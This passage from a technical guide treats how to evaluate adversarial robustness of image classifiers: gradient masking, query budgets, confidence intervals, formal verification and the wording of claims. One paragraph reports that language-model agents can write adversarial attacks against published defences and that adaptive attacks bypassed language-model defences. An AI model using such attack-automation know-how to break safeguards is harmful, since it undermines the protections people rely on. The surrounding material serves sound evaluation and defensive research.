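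Optimality is relative to the attacks in the comparison, which matters for models with steps. Scionis and colleagues compared only gradient-based attacks. If all of them miss the same adversarial examples, B is too large and each attack looks better than it is. For example, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack left almost the same ℓ2 accuracy on Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. A comparison of just those two would probably have given both a high score, although the Boundary Attack broke hundreds more images.

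Automated masking detectors need similar care. *Auto-ART*, an open-source testing tool from 2026, reports that its preliminary screening detects 92% of masked configurations (11 of 12), but the tool's author chose one of the detector's thresholds on the same 12. That threshold treats a large average gradient norm as a sign of masking, so a flat stretch in front of a step, where the gradient is zero, would pass. The tool also compares white-box and black-box attacks, which is more likely to reveal a step, but it flags a model only when at least two of its three signals indicate masking.

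Language-model agents can now write some of the attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the paper and the code and has to produce adversarial examples. In the conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do considerably better. An agent suits the seventh step of the protocol well, because an evaluator can check its adversarial examples without trusting the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypassed defences of language models themselves.

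### A budget for 1,000 images

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 MNIST images and 12 million queries, and tests only perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 2. Each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query. That allows 12,000 queries per image, as in the largest suites of Scionis and colleagues. The model classifies 980 of the images correctly before any attack. The results below are invented, but they resemble those for the MNIST network with threshold filters. The example omits FAB for brevity.

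| Attack | Queries per image | Images attacked | Total queries | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, two losses, five starts each | 2,000 | 980 | 1.96 million | 780 |
| Surrogate gradients, ten runs | 2,000 | 780 | 1.56 million | 400 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 400 | 2.00 million | 250 |
| Boundary Attack | 10,000 | 250 | 2.50 million | 160 |
| Attack designed for the model | 10,000 | 160 | 1.60 million | 130 |

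The total is 9.62 million queries. Running all five attacks in full on all 980 images would take 28.4 million, more than twice the budget. The comparison set of 100 images adds about 1.9 million, because every attack has to run even on images that earlier attacks have broken. This leaves about half a million queries, enough for one more short attack on the 130 survivors.

The measured robust accuracy is 130/1,000, or 13.0%. Its standard error is √(0.13 × 0.87/1,000), or 1.06 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 15.1%. This interval estimates the accuracy that the same suite would measure on other images from the same source. It doesn't account for adversarial examples that the suite missed, so true robust accuracy could be below 10.9%, and only the upper end is a valid bound. An evaluator who wants to state only that bound can use a one-sided one, which is slightly tighter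 and puts true robust accuracy at no more than 14.7% with 95% confidence.

If no image had survived, the formula would give a misleading standard error of zero. The exact one-sided limit for 0 survivors out of 1,000 is 0.3%.

A larger sample would narrow the interval but leave fewer queries for each image. With 4,000 images, the margin would shrink from 2.1 points to 1.0, and the average budget would fall to 3,000 queries per image. That would not be worthwhile in this example, because the Boundary Attack and the attack designed for the model together lowered accuracy by 12 points, far more than the margin of error.

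Comparisons between two models should use the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 55 survive only on model A and 40 survive only on model B. A leads by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about √(55 + 40)/1,000, or 1.0 point. The 95% margin is 1.9 points, which is larger than the lead, so the result is not enough to tell which model is more accurate under this suite.

### Closing the gap from below

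A lower bound on robust accuracy needs a proof, for each image counted as robust, that no permitted change alters the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of images with such a proof.

One common method, bound propagation, follows the whole set of permitted images through the network. For example, if the threshold filter outputs 1.34(x − 0.3) above 0.3 and the attacker may raise a black pixel to 0.5, the filter's output lies between 0 and 0.268. The method computes such a range, or a pair of linear bounds, for every neuron, layer by layer. If the bounds guarantee that the true label's score stays above all the others, the image is safe. The filter's gradient at a black pixel is zero, but its range covers all permitted pixel values, including those above the threshold, so the proof cannot miss an adversarial example because of a step.

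The ranges are usually too wide because they include combinations of values that no real image produces. Exact verification avoids this by treating each ReLU that could be either on or off as a yes-or-no variable and searching the combinations, using bounds to rule out most of them. Given enough time, it either proves that an image is safe or finds an adversarial example.

Exact solvers can be slow even on MNIST. *E-Globe* (2026) reports an average of 161 seconds per image on ten images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Attacking first saves much of this work. In *Veriphi* (2026), attacks broke 40% of 512 MNIST images at the same budget, and the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The *Veriphi* times are for bound propagation, which is much faster than an exact solver but leaves some images undecided.

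The remaining uncertainty depends on the network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) gives these results for small adversarially trained networks. The comparison figures, from Croce and Hein, are for an earlier MNIST network trained in a way that makes proofs easier.

| Network | Proved safe | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for proofs | 93.3% | 94.0% | 0.6 points |
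| MNIST, small | 75.5% | 76.5% | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10, small | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 54.5% | 65.0% | 10.5 points |

For the last three networks, verifying an image took between 4 and 18 seconds on average. Bound propagation can handle networks with millions of neurons, but its bounds loosen as the budget grows, so on large models the gap is often too wide to be useful.

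Robustness is harder to certify in norms other than ℓ∞. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard methods give each neuron its own range, which amounts to enclosing a ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 32 times for 1,000 neurons. The paper's method keeps more of the original shape. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it raised certified accuracy in ℓ2 by 17% to 57.5%, and by up to 63.5% with a search over cases.

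Robustness to ℓ0 attacks is hard to verify because an attacker can choose from so many combinations of pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) group these sets, try to prove each group safe as a whole, and split the groups for which the proof fails. With up to five pixels changed, they verified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks (75 seconds on average) and 85.9% on convolutional networks (151 seconds). The best earlier method verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

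Verification software is improving through regular competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which eight teams worked on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The software can still be wrong, and *Auto-ART* cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Attacks provide a simple check. If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image that a verifier has declared safe, one of the two programs has an error.

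In the budget example, the evaluator would only need to verify the 130 survivors. At 161 seconds each, this would take 5.8 hours instead of 44 hours for all 980 images, though ℓ2 proofs may well take longer. Suppose the verifier proves 95 images safe and runs out of time on the other 35. Robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is then between 9.5% and 13.0%. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to 7.7% to 15.1% for images in general, and this time the lower end does limit the true value.

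### Wording the claim

The word "robust" suggests a proof, so it should be kept for images that a verifier has certified. The other results in the example support narrower statements:

| Evidence | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|
| 130 of 1,000 images survived every attack | "Robust accuracy on these images is at most 13.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 2." |
| The verifier ran out of time on 35 survivors | "No attack we tried broke these 35 images, and we could not prove them safe." |
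| The verifier certified 95 survivors | "The model is robust on these 95 images at this budget." |
| 780 images survived Auto-PGD, and 130 survived all attacks | "Auto-PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 650 images." |

The full claim should also specify each attack and its implementation, the number of steps, restarts and queries, any surrogate gradients, and how the evaluator chose the images. It should list the untested norms. Readers need to know who ran the attacks, since an author who tests their own defence has less incentive to break it than a critic does.

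For the released MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a supportable claim would read: "At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 88.5% of the 10,000 test images survived AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, a search through the network's linear regions left 3.2% accuracy on 500 images." If someone found adversarial examples for more of the test images, 88.5% would be too high an estimate of true robustness, but the first sentence would still correctly report the test.
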